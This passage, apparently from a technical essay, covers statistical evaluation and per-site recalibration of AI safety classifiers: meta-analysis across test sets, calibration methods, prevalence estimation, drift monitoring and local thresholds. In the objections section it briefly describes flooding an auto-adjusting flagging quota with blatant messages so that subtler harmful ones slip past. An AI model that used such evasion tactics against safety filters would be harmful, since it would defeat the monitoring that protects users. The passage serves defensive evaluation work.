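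For a safety classifier, how to pool results depends on who uses the scores. If one central team reviews the highest-scoring messages from all sites, comparisons between messages from different sites matter too. In the first example, a team that reviewed everything above 0.5 would find 90 of the 100 harmful messages, but it would also review every harmless message at site A and miss every harmful one at site B. The stacked AUROC does not show this difference between the sites.

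Stacking also lets the largest site dominate an error rate. A high false-alarm rate at a small toxicology service would barely change the pooled rate, just as a low overall rate can obscure refusals of virologists' questions.

### How random-effects meta-analysis works

The method needs two numbers from each site: an estimate *y*ᵢ, such as a false-alarm rate on a suitable scale, and its sampling variance *s*ᵢ², which is the square of its standard error. It then assumes that

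*y*ᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, *s*ᵢ²) and θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²).

Here θᵢ is the true performance at site *i*. The estimate differs from it by chance because the tester labelled only a sample. The true values also vary across sites, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, the classifier performs equally well at every site and all the variation in the estimates is sampling error.

To find τ², the analyst starts by weighting each site by its precision, *a*ᵢ = 1/*s*ᵢ², and calculates the weighted average ȳ. The next step is to measure how far the estimates lie from that average:

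*Q* = Σ *a*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − ȳ)².

With *k* sites and no real differences between them, *Q* would be about *k* − 1. The DerSimonian-Laird method, which van Klaveren and colleagues used, converts the excess into an estimate of the between-site variance:

τ² = [*Q* − (*k* − 1)] / [Σ*a*ᵢ − Σ*a*ᵢ²/Σ*a*ᵢ].

If the result is negative, the analyst sets τ² to zero. The final weights include both kinds of variance, *w*ᵢ = 1/(*s*ᵢ² + τ²), and the average performance is

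μ = Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, with a standard error of 1/√Σ*w*ᵢ.

When τ² is large compared with the sampling variances, all the sites get similar weights. Even a million extra messages from one site improve only the estimate for that site. The choice of weights can change the pooled result considerably. For the head-injury model, van Klaveren and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 with weights based on sampling variance alone. One hospital raised the second average because its estimate was high and its standard error was unusually small for so few patients.

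Two intervals describe the uncertainty. A confidence interval shows how precisely the analyst knows the average. Snell and colleagues, in their 2017 study, recommend the Hartung-Knapp version, especially when there are few sites:

μ ± *t*₍ₖ₋₁₎ × *q* × SE, where *q*² = Σ*w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − μ)²/(*k* − 1).

The multiplier *t* comes from the *t*-distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, which is wider than the normal distribution when *k* is small. The factor *q* widens the interval further if the estimates are more scattered than τ² implies.

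A prediction interval gives the range in which the true performance at a new, similar site should fall:

μ ± *t*₍ₖ₋₂₎ × √(τ² + SE²).

Adding sites reduces the standard error, so the confidence interval keeps shrinking, but the prediction interval cannot shrink below the real variation between sites. Riley and colleagues (2016) give an example from 364 general practices. QRISK2, which predicts cardiovascular disease, had an average AUROC of 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88, and a practice deciding whether to use the model needs this range.

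### A worked example

Hu tested the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier on the seven public test sets of Safety-Flag. The table gives the model's false-alarm rates on the logit scale, where the sampling variance of a rate *p* from *n* items is 1/[*np*(1 − *p*)]. The calculation assumes 100 harmless items per set, although Ethics has 106, which makes almost no difference.

| Test set | False-alarm rate | Logit, *y* | Variance, *s*² | First weight, *a* | Final weight, *w* |
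|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 30% | −0.85 | 0.048 | 21.0 | 2.84 |
| XSTest | 21% | −1.32 | 0.060 | 16.6 | 2.74 |
| Ethics | 12% | −1.99 | 0.095 | 10.6 | 2.50 |
| WildGuard | 12% | −1.99 | 0.095 | 10.6 | 2.50 |
| Aegis | 15% | −1.73 | 0.078 | 12.8 | 2.61 |
| ToxiChat | 4% | −3.18 | 0.260 | 3.8 | 1.77 |
| ToxiGen | 12% | −1.99 | 0.095 | 10.6 | 2.50 |

The first weights give an average logit of −1.60 and a *Q* of 27.8, whereas *Q* would be about 6 if the true rates were all equal. The remaining steps are below.

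| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between-site variance, τ² | (27.8 − 6)/71.6 | 0.305, so τ is 0.55 |
| Average logit, μ | −31.13/17.46 | −1.78, or a rate of 14.4% |
| Standard error | 1/√17.46 | 0.239 |
| Hartung-Knapp interval | −1.78 ± 2.45 × 1.07 × 0.239 | −2.41 to −1.16, or 8.3% to 23.9% |
| Prediction interval | −1.78 ± 2.57 × √(0.305 + 0.057) | −3.33 to −0.24, or 3.5% to 44.1% |

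Combining the items from all seven sites into one sample would give 106 false alarms in 700, a rate of 15.1% with a 95% interval from 12.7% to 18.0%. The average is about the same, but the interval contains only one of the seven observed rates. A company that used this interval to predict the rate at its own site would be far too confident.

The prediction interval is very wide, but the same calculation also gives the probability that the false-alarm rate will fall above or below a particular limit. On a new test set of this kind, the model has about a 26% chance of a false-alarm rate below 10% and about a 15% chance of one above 25%. A company that could not tolerate more than 10% would do better to look for another model or test this one on its own traffic first.

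The 14.4% is the rate at the median site, because it was converted back from an average logit. Under this model, the mean rate across sites is higher, about 16%, because high rates pull it up. The difference is small here, but it grows with τ.

### I-squared and the size of the variation

Many meta-analyses summarise heterogeneity with a percentage called I-squared:

*I*² = [*Q* − (*k* − 1)]/*Q*.

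For Qwen2.5-7B, *I*² is (27.8 − 6)/27.8, or 78%. This is an estimate of the share of variation in the sites' results that comes from real differences between sites, with sampling error accounting for the other 22%. It doesn't measure how large those differences are. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a review of methods, explains that *I*² estimates the ratio τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the typical sampling variance. Larger samples reduce σ² and so raise *I*², even if the sites stay the same.

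The next table keeps the between-site variance at 0.305 and changes only the number of harmless items per test set.

| Harmless items per set | Typical sampling variance | *I*² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.419 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.084 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.0084 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 99.7% |

In *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) artificially enlarged the studies in a real meta-analysis. The estimates of τ² stayed the same on average, while *I*² rose to nearly 100%.

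Large samples can make *I*² high even when sites differ little. This problem is worse for safety classifiers than for most medical studies because classifier logs can be enormous. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is between 0.9% and 1.1% at nearly every site, and each site supplies a million harmless messages. *I*² would be about 96%, although few operators would care about the difference. With small samples, *I*² can be low even when the variation between sites matters a great deal.

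According to the same review, there is no theoretical basis for calling heterogeneity high above a fixed percentage, such as 50%. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I2 in Meta‐Analysis* recommends reporting τ and a prediction interval, which express the variation in units a reader can use. τ is still hard to interpret on the logit scale, so the prediction interval is more useful for an error rate.

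### Which measures can be pooled, and on what scale

The random-effects model assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution, which is symmetrical and has no upper or lower limit, but an AUROC cannot exceed 1. If a classifier averages 0.95, it can do much worse at some sites but only slightly better at others. With a between-site standard deviation of 0.03 and ten sites, the upper end of the prediction interval would be 1.02.

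Snell and colleagues looked for better scales by simulating 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients for each of 63 combinations of prediction model and between-study variation, so that sampling error almost disappeared. The distribution of the AUROC was skewed when the predictors' effects varied between studies, and a logit transformation removed most of the skew. The table lists the scales their results support.

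| Measure | Scale for pooling |
|---|---|
| AUROC | logit: ln[AUROC/(1 − AUROC)] |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | natural logarithm |
| Calibration slope | none needed |
| Calibration intercept | none needed, though it can be skewed if predictor effects vary widely |

The standard error has to be on the same scale as the estimate. Dividing the standard error of an AUROC by AUROC × (1 − AUROC) gives the approximate standard error on the logit scale, so an AUROC of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.02 becomes a logit of 2.20 with a standard error of 0.22. Taking the logarithm of the calibration ratio also makes it unimportant whether the ratio is observed-to-expected or expected-to-observed, because swapping them only changes the sign.

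The choice of scale has little effect on the average but can change the prediction interval. When Snell and colleagues pooled QRISK2's AUROC across 25 general practices, the prediction interval was 0.69 to 0.97 on the original scale and 0.67 to 0.92 on the logit scale.

Van Klaveren and colleagues had earlier reached the opposite conclusion for their head-injury model, because the untransformed AUROCs looked closer to a normal distribution. Their interval was 0.60 to 0.95 on the untransformed scale and 0.58 to 0.89 on the logit scale. But their hospitals had a median of 33 patients each, and such small samples make it difficult to separate the shape of the true distribution from sampling error. The simulation avoids that problem, so the logit scale is the better default.

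No transformation makes expected calibration error (ECE) suitable for pooling. ECE is biased upward in small samples, and averaging over more sites doesn't remove that bias. The classifier would also appear worse calibrated at sites with fewer labels, so some of the apparent variation between sites would only reflect how many items each tester labelled.

Stacking the items reduces this bias, which is why Hu uses a stacked ECE as the main measure. But stacking lets opposite errors cancel. Suppose a guard is always 90% confident, and 80% of its verdicts are right at one site and 100% at another of the same size. The ECE is 10% at each site and zero in the stacked data. The result can also depend heavily on which sites are in the stack. When Hu left out one test set at a time, the ranking of the five main models by F1 never changed. Leaving out any of the seven sets except XSTest and WildGuard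 changed their ranking by ECE, and leaving out Aegis changed it most.

The calibration intercept and slope are better to pool because they keep the direction of the error. If scores are too high at one site and too low at another, the difference appears as variation between sites instead of cancelling out.

### The chance of good performance at a new site

A model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated at almost every site. Riley and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that was tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The average ratio of expected to observed cases was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.32, so on average the model predicted almost exactly the right number of cases. But the prediction interval ran from 0.38 to 2.72, so at a new site the model might predict fewer than half the true number of cases or more than twice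 as many.

Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, used such results to estimate the probability that a model would perform well at a new site. They defined good performance as an AUROC (or its equivalent for survival times) of at least 0.7 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. They estimated the probability of meeting both conditions with and without recalibration, which here meant re-estimating the baseline risk from the new site's data.

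| Model | Sites | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after breast cancer | 8 countries | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Deep vein thrombosis | 12 studies | 0.04 | 0.03 |

For breast cancer, the slope averaged 0.99 without recalibration, but its prediction interval was 0.41 to 1.58. Recalibration narrowed the interval to 0.93 to 1.08. The 0.67 figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers estimated each country's baseline risk from the same patients they used to test the model.

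Recalibration did not raise the thrombosis model's probability of good performance, for a reason that also applies to classifiers. Changing the intercept of a logistic model adds a constant to every logit, which affects neither the ranking nor the calibration slope, so the conditions on AUROC and slope stayed as hard to meet as before. The average AUROC was 0.69, below the required 0.7. Recalibration did narrow the prediction interval for the expected-to-observed ratio from 0.41–2.54 to 1.05–1.14, but the definition of "good" did not include this ratio. The probability of good performance depends heavily on the definition, and rose from 0.03 to 0.73 when the conditions were relaxed to an AUROC of 0.65 and a slope between 0.8 and 1.2.

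A company could define good performance for a safety classifier as a miss rate below 10% and a false-alarm rate below 1%. The probability that a site meets both conditions depends on how often they fail together, so the company could not just multiply the probabilities of meeting each one. If each condition holds at 70% of sites, both hold at 49% if they are unrelated, at 70% if they always fail together, and at 40% if they never do. With one threshold for all sites, a site where scores run high will tend to have more false alarms and fewer misses, so the two conditions may often fail at different sites. Multivariate meta-analysis accounts for this by pooling the two rates jointly and estimating the correlation between them.

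### Calibration curves from many sites

A pooled intercept and slope can miss errors in part of the score range, just as a single site's intercept and slope can. Barreñada and colleagues developed ways to pool whole calibration curves. In one of these, a two-stage method, the analyst fits a smooth curve at each site and reads off the estimated frequency of the outcome at 100 predicted probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. At each of those points, a random-effects meta-analysis combines the sites' values on the logit scale. Joining the averages gives the curve for a typical site, and joining the ends of the prediction intervals gives a band around it.

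For a safety classifier, the band at a score of 0.9 would show the likely range, at a new site, for the proportion of messages with that score that are harmful. If the band ran from 0.3 to 0.95, a moderator at that site could not treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% probability of harm, even if the average curve were exactly 0.9 at that score.

Barreñada and colleagues also tested a one-stage method, a single logistic regression in which each site has its own curve but the curves share a common distribution. The curve for a site with few labels is therefore estimated partly from the other sites' data, which moves it towards the average. In tests on artificial patients modelled on ten real hospitals, this method usually gave the most accurate curves for individual sites when samples were small. They recommend the one-stage method for individual sites' curves, and the two-stage method with splines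 for the average curve and its band.

In their simulations, curves that ignored the sites were considerably less accurate than those from either method. The 95% bands were generally too narrow, especially where there were few data, so a new site would fall outside them more than 5% of the time. Guard models put most of their scores near 0 or 1, which leaves few data in the middle, where a threshold for human review might lie. The 95% also applies to each point on the curve separately, so a new site's whole curve is less likely to stay inside the band than any single point on it.

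### Few sites, rare errors and overlapping data

The prediction interval needs at least three sites, but three are rarely enough. The multiplier *t* is 12.7 with three sites, 4.3 with four, 2.6 with seven and 2.2 with twelve. If Qwen2.5-7B had shown the same average and variation on only three test sets, its interval would have run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

Even seven sites give only an imprecise estimate of τ. In the worked example, the estimate is 0.55, and the Q-profile, a standard method, gives a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.5. Small meta-analyses are normal in medicine. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites surveys in which the median number of studies was seven, six or three.

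*Prediction of incident atrial fibrillation in community-based electronic health records* used a Bayesian method because standard prediction intervals can be unreliable when there are few studies or a mix of large and small ones. A Bayesian analyst states beforehand which values of τ are plausible, then updates that judgement using the data. With three or four sites, the starting judgement strongly influences the result, so a careful analyst would report how the interval changes under other reasonable assumptions.

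Rare errors cause a different problem. If a classifier raises no false alarms at a site, the logit of its rate is minus infinity and the calculation fails. A common fix adds half a false alarm and half a correct verdict to the site's counts. Suppose ten sites each test 100 harmless items, with one false alarm in total. After this correction, the pooled rate is about 0.65%, although the actual rate in the data is 0.1%. At the false-alarm rates that developers report for dangerous-capability classifiers, most of the pooled estimate could come from the correction.

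A binomial model avoids it by using the counts directly:

*x*ᵢ ~ Binomial(*n*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) and logit(*p*ᵢ) = μ + *u*ᵢ, with *u*ᵢ ~ N(0, τ²),

where *x*ᵢ is the number of false alarms among *n*ᵢ harmless items. A site with no false alarms now counts as evidence of a low rate, and stronger evidence if it has more items. For the ten sites, the model gives the expected 0.1%. It cannot create information, however, and one false alarm reveals almost nothing about how much the sites differ.

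All these formulas also assume that the sites are independent. Public test sets often violate this assumption by reusing one another's prompts, as BeaverTails and Aegis do. In an extreme case, if every test set in the worked example were entered twice, the confidence interval would narrow from 8–24% to 10–20% and the prediction interval from 3–44% to 5–36%, even though no items were added. Real sites can overlap too, for example when one customer appears in the results for French, a coding product and June. An analyst can pool across languages, products or periods separately, or use a model with a separate variance for each of the three.

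### When is a new site comparable?

*A 7-Step Guideline for Qualitative Synthesis and Meta-Analysis of Observational Studies* states that a prediction interval applies to a new site drawn at random from the same population as the sites in the analysis. For Qwen2.5-7B, that population is roughly English public test sets with a balanced mix of harmful and harmless items. The range from 3.5% to 44.1% is therefore a reasonable forecast for an eighth test set of this kind, but not for a hospital's chatbot, whose ordinary messages are probably easier to classify and whose specialised ones may be harder.

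An analyst can partly check the interval by leaving out each site in turn and predicting its rate from the others. The six sets other than BeaverTails give an interval of 4% to 32%, which just includes the 30% observed in BeaverTails. Leaving out ToxiChat instead gives an interval of 5% to 43%, which just excludes ToxiChat's observed rate of 4%, although sampling error could explain that. The check works only for the kinds of sites already in the data.

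The sites that supply data may also differ from those that don't. Data from ten consumer chat products would give a narrow prediction interval, but that interval would be of little use for predicting how the classifier performs at a law firm that forbids reviewers to read its conversations.

Sometimes the sites fall into distinct groups, which a single normal distribution describes badly. The small version of HaloGuard had false-alarm rates of about 16% to 23% for most groups of languages but over 60% for Hindi and Thai. Pooling them all would produce an average that fits no language well and an interval too wide to be useful. Meta-regression instead lets the average depend on a feature of the site, such as its language or the length of its conversations. A new site can then use the prediction for sites like itself.

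With few sites, almost any feature can seem to explain the differences. In the breast-cancer analysis, Snell and colleagues found that an indicator for the country with the poorest calibration explained much of the heterogeneity. Excluding that country raised the probability of good performance without recalibration from 0.22 to 0.32, but removing the worst result will usually make the rest look more consistent. The researchers had a plausible reason to treat the country separately, since the risk of death there seemed to change differently over time. Even so, no one could know in advance whether a new country would resemble that one or the other seven.

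## Can a classifier be adjusted to each site?

A site with some data of its own can adjust the classifier's output directly instead of guessing which other sites it resembles. Recalibration greatly improved the breast-cancer model's chances of performing well at a new site but didn't improve the thrombosis model's, so it matters what each adjustment can change. The usual methods change only how the site uses the classifier's scores.

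### Moving the threshold

The simplest adjustment is a separate threshold for each site. Where harm is rare, setting it requires no labels. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a threshold that flags the top 1% of a site's messages has a false-alarm rate between 0.99% and 1%, because nearly all the flagged messages must be harmless. Such a threshold would have brought the monitors that flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M back to about 1%.

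Where harm is more common, reviewers first have to find a sample of harmless messages. If a threshold flags ten of 1,000 such messages, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that, for any distribution of scores, the true rate exceeds the target by at most √(1.84/*m*) with 95% confidence, where *m* is the number of harmless messages. For 1,000 messages that is 4.3 percentage points, which is too loose for a 1% target. The paper also notes that controlling false alarms does not limit misses.

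Raising a site's threshold to reduce false alarms can make the classifier miss many more harmful messages. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless messages and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and 5% misses. At a toxicology service, harmless messages look more alarming and their mean score is 1.5, so the same threshold flags 20% of them. Raising it to 3.83 brings false alarms back to 1% but increases misses to 43%, because changing the threshold only moves the classifier to a different point on the site's ROC curve.

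### Changing the probabilities

If reviewers read the score as a probability, the site also needs to correct the probabilities. Three common methods are versions of one formula:

logit(new *p*) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*).

An intercept shift keeps *b* at 1 and changes *a*, which multiplies every item's odds of harm by the same factor. Temperature scaling keeps *a* at 0 and divides every logit by a temperature *T*, so *b* is 1/*T*. A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5. Platt scaling estimates both *a* and *b* from labelled items, using the same regression that gives the calibration intercept and slope.

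The table shows each method applied to the same four scores. The intercept shift divides the odds by 9, which is the right correction when prevalence falls from 50% to 10% and nothing else changes.

| Original score | Temperature of 2 | Intercept shift | Platt scaling (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

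Temperature scaling can't correct a change in prevalence. At the new prevalence, a score of 0.5 should become 0.1, but it stays at 0.5 at every temperature because its logit is zero. A temperature of 2 also raises the lowest score from 0.10 to 0.25, although harm has become rarer.

All four columns rank the items in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. Any adjustment that always gives a higher output for a higher score leaves the AUROC unchanged. If a guard ranks a site's messages poorly, none of these methods will improve the ranking.

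Isotonic regression is more flexible and needs more labels. It assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises, and it merges neighbouring items until the observed frequencies meet that condition. For the ten messages in the earlier example, it would give 0 to the four lowest scores, 0.5 to the next two, 0.67 to the next three and 1 to the highest. The site would then treat every message that scores above 0.97 as certainly harmful because of one message. Merging also creates ties, which raise the AUROC on those ten messages from 0.83 to 0.90. This gain comes from fitting and testing on the same data and would probably disappear on new messages.

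### How well does temperature scaling work?

Hu fitted one temperature to each of six general-purpose models. The values ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so all six had been overconfident. At a temperature of 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. No verdict changed, so Llama-3.1-8B still wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items, although its ECE fell from 37% to 12%.

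Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items pooled from seven balanced test sets and measured the ECE on the other half, so every test set contributed to both halves. The result shows that a single temperature can correct much of a model's overconfidence, but it does not show that the same temperature will work at a site that supplied no labels.

Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this. They fitted temperatures on XSTest and applied them to the other test sets. For WildGuardMix, they also fitted new temperatures on 100 items from its own training portion. The table gives the ECE on WildGuardMix.

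| Guard and task | No adjustment | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from 100 local items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama-Guard3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama-Guard, responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama-Guard3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

In every row of the table, a temperature fitted on a hundred local labels gave better calibration than one fitted on data from elsewhere, which is encouraging for small sites. But Llama-Guard missed 61% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, and it would still miss them after temperature scaling unless the site also lowered its threshold.

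A temperature tuned on some formats can still help on others. Pham and colleagues tuned one on their training formats and tested it on agent records and on policies supplied with each item. Average ECE was 18.5%, compared with 30.0% for the guard trained without any calibration step. Training the guard to give consistent confidence across formats lowered ECE to 7.9%, but a company that only receives scores can't change the model.

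Confident errors are especially hard to repair afterwards. Lek and colleagues counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard ranked items well but made considerably more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard. Temperature scaling would lower the confidence of those verdicts, but it would lower the confidence of equally confident correct verdicts by the same amount, so a reviewer still couldn't tell which to check.

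### Corrections from a blank prompt

Contextual calibration, the blank-prompt correction that multiplied WildGuard's odds of harm by about 200, needs no labelled examples. It runs the classifier on a blank prompt, treats any preference for one label as bias because there is nothing to judge, and divides that bias out of later scores.

Llama-Guard gives a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of harm by 0.755/0.245, or about 3. Aegis-Guard-Defensive gives it only 29.4%, so the correction multiplies the odds by about 0.4. This is an intercept shift, but it comes from the guard and its instructions, so it is the same at every site and can't correct for a site's prevalence.

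In Liu and colleagues' tests, contextual calibration reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for five of six guards, mostly by three points or less. For the sixth, WildGuard, it raised average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, contextual calibration made seven of nine guards worse, while temperature scaling improved eight of nine. Liu and colleagues conclude that no method is sufficient. Even with the best adjustment for each guard, the lowest average ECE on prompts was 14.0%.

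They also tried batch calibration, which replaces the blank prompt with the guard's average prediction on the site's unlabelled traffic. This uses local data but corrects for prevalence as if it were bias. If 1% of messages are harmful, a perfectly calibrated guard's average predicted probability of harm is 1%. Batch calibration would multiply the odds of harm by 99, so a message with a 1% chance of being harmful would score 0.5. The opposite error occurred on the test sets that contain only harmful prompts, where WildGuard's ECE rose from about 5% to between 25% and 31%.

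### Estimating prevalence without labels

A better use of unlabelled traffic is to estimate the site's prevalence and then apply the prevalence formula to the scores. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate prevalence with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each verdict to each kind of item. With two classes, the calculation is the Rogan-Gladen formula again, with the classifier in place of the judge.

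The earlier two-score classifier gives 0.9 to 90% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones. At the site where 1% of messages were harmful, 10.8% of all messages scored 0.9. The estimated prevalence is (10.8 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 1%, which is correct.

Saerens and colleagues proposed another method in 2002, based on the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) sets out the steps. The tester starts with the prevalence in the development data, converts every score to that prevalence, and takes the average of the converted scores as the new estimate. The tester then repeats both steps on the original scores, using each new estimate in turn, until the estimate stops changing. For the two-score classifier, the estimates fall from 50% to 18.6%, 9.5%, 6.3% and eventually 1%.

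Lipton and colleagues' method works with uncalibrated scores, as long as the classifier flags harmful items at a different rate from harmless ones. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that EM needs full calibration and a reasonably accurate classifier, and that it performs best in practice on bias-corrected scores. Most guard models are overconfident, so a site would have to recalibrate them on labelled data before using EM.

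Like the prevalence formula, both methods assume that only the prevalence has changed. A new language can break this assumption. If a Hindi site had the small HaloGuard's false-alarm rate of 68.5% (against 22.1% in English) and no harmful messages, the formula with English error rates would give a prevalence of 60%. Smaller differences also matter when harm is rare. If the two-score classifier's false-alarm rate were 11% at the new site instead of 10%, the estimated prevalence would be 2.2% instead of 1%.

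A new policy causes a different failure. If a platform decides that victims' reports are harmless, the messages and their scores stay the same, so no calculation on unlabelled scores can detect the change. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, simulated both problems for a system that sorts requests by purpose and acts only on those it classifies with confidence. When requests that the system could not handle rose to 30% of traffic, only 75.3% of its automatic decisions were right. Exact reweighting for the new mix restored this to 93.5%, but the system then handled only 45.5% of requests automatically. When the correct answers changed but the requests did not, reweighting could not help because the scores had not changed. Recalibrating with fresh labels corrected for a small change of this kind, but the system then made only about half as many automatic decisions.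 After a larger change, the recalibrated system made none.

The opposite assumption is that a given score means the same probability of harm at both sites, and only the mix of scores differs. The site can then keep its old calibration curve and average the resulting probabilities. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) simulated what happens when a tester makes the wrong assumption.

| What stays the same between sites | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate under the right assumption | Estimate under the wrong one |
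|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Scores within each class | weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Meaning of each score | strong | 60% | 58% | 63% |
| Meaning of each score | weak | 33% | 33% | 98% |

The wrong assumption made the estimates only a few percentage points worse when the classifier was strong, but useless when it was weak. The method is therefore least reliable at the sites that most need correction, where the classifier is bad at separating harmful from harmless messages. Labelling a small sample from the site is the only direct way to find out which assumption holds.

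### Borrowing strength from other sites

A site with few labels can either trust its own noisy estimate or use the average correction for all sites. Partial pooling is a compromise that weights the site's own estimate by its precision:

correction = average + *w* × (site's estimate − average), with *w* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true corrections across sites, which a random-effects meta-analysis can estimate, and *s* is the standard error of the site's own estimate. Suppose the average intercept shift is −1.0 and τ is 0.5. The estimated shift is −2.0 at two sites, but one has far more labels.

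| | Large site | Small site |
|---|---|---|
| Site's own estimate | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Standard error | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Weight on its own estimate, *w* | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Pooled correction | −1.86 | −1.20 |
| A score of 0.9 becomes | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The large site's correction stays close to its own estimate, while the small site's moves most of the way to the average. A score of 0.9 would become 0.55 at both sites if each used only its own estimate, and 0.77 if each used the average correction.

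Partial pooling reduces the typical error across many sites but can increase the error at an unusual one. If the small site is a toxicology service that needs a shift of −2.0, pooling leaves its scores too high. The operator can reduce this problem by pooling only similar sites, so that the estimated shift for a Hindi service is drawn towards those for other Hindi services rather than the English average.

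The same idea works for prevalence. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) adds imaginary prior observations, called pseudo-counts, to each round of the EM method. If the count in one round is 5 harmful messages among 100, and the prior adds 200 messages, 2 of them harmful, the next estimate is 7/300, or 2.3%, instead of 5%.

For a site with no labels, *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) recommends fitting one temperature to data from several domains, because the combined data are more likely to resemble the new site. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) fits a temperature to each domain and trains a linear model to predict the right temperature for new items. This should work better when the domains need different temperatures, but the linear model's predictions are reliable only for sites similar to those in the data.

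### Drift

An adjustment may become wrong within months, because users, policies, attackers and the screened model all change. Wu and Resnick used Perspective scores and labels for comments from August 2021 to estimate the share of toxic comments on news topics in each week of 2022. The weekly estimates averaged 12.9% on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. They assume that the August labels were still a reliable basis for interpreting scores more than a year later, which can't be checked from the scores alone.

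The easiest way to monitor a classifier is to compare the distribution of its scores each week with an earlier one. Lipton and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test for a change in prevalence. The test is quick because it needs no new labels, but an alarm may equally mean that the content has changed, and the test can't detect a new policy.

A labelled random sample can detect all these changes, but slowly. If a site's false-alarm rate doubles from 1% to 2%, reviewers need about 900 harmless messages to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alert. At 200 a week that takes more than a month, and testing every week raises the risk of a false alert. In Priye and colleagues' simulation, monitoring detected a 2.5% change in the correct answers only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks.

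A third check is to send the same known test messages through every site each day. This gives no information about users, but any change in the scores must come from the software or its settings. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, this check could have revealed on the first day that the classifiers were off.

### Objections to local adjustment

With local thresholds, a service may block a message in one product and allow it in another, which users could reasonably consider unfair. But with HaloGuard's rates, a single threshold would also be unequal, flagging harmless Hindi prompts three times as often as harmless English ones. This disparity is a good reason to adjust thresholds for ordinary content moderation. It is a weaker reason for dangerous-capability classifiers, because an attacker can move to the site with the most lenient threshold. A developer that relaxes the threshold on a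 site for biologists therefore needs to control who can use that site.

Every adjustment also creates another version to secure and audit. A service with 200 customers could have 200 thresholds, and one wrong setting might go unnoticed for months. Attackers can also exploit thresholds that adjust automatically. If a site always flags the top 1% of 100,000 weekly messages, someone could send 1,000 blatant messages from throwaway accounts, fill nearly the whole quota, and let subtler ones through. Much of this risk is manageable if all sites share one classifier and each adjustment consists of one or two numbers that a central team logs and keeps within fixed limits. The team can also calculate thresholds from older traffic and approve large changes by hand. Auditors would still have to check error rates at individual sites, since testing the shared classifier once doesn't show how well each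 threshold works on local traffic.

Overfitting is the hardest problem to avoid at small sites. Priye and colleagues calculated how many labelled decisions are needed to show that at least 90% of a system's automatic decisions are right, when the true figure is 95%. For an 80% chance of showing this, one group needs 179 labelled decisions, while fifty groups need 450 each, or 22,500 in total. If the true figure is 91%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

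The study also tested ways of combining groups so that the system could safely decide more cases automatically. When the error rates were known exactly, the best grouping raised the share of automatic decisions by 15.7 percentage points over a simple baseline. Choosing the grouping from limited data gained only 0.5 points, because the procedure favoured groupings that looked good by chance. Using one set of data to propose groupings and another to choose between them raised the gain to 6.0 points.

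A site can take the same precaution by fitting its adjustment on some labels, testing it on others, and keeping the shared setting unless the local one does better. With only 100 labels, estimating a single number and pooling it with estimates from similar sites would be safer than fitting an isotonic curve.

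## Should developers report the variation instead of the average?

A site with too few labels to adjust a classifier depends on the developer's published error rates, which are usually averages. Averages are easy to compare and show roughly how many errors to expect in total. But a company decides whether to use a classifier, and at what threshold, for its own product, and the errors affect that product's users. A classifier that refuses 0.05% of all questions could still refuse half of those from a small profession.

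### A choice that averages get wrong

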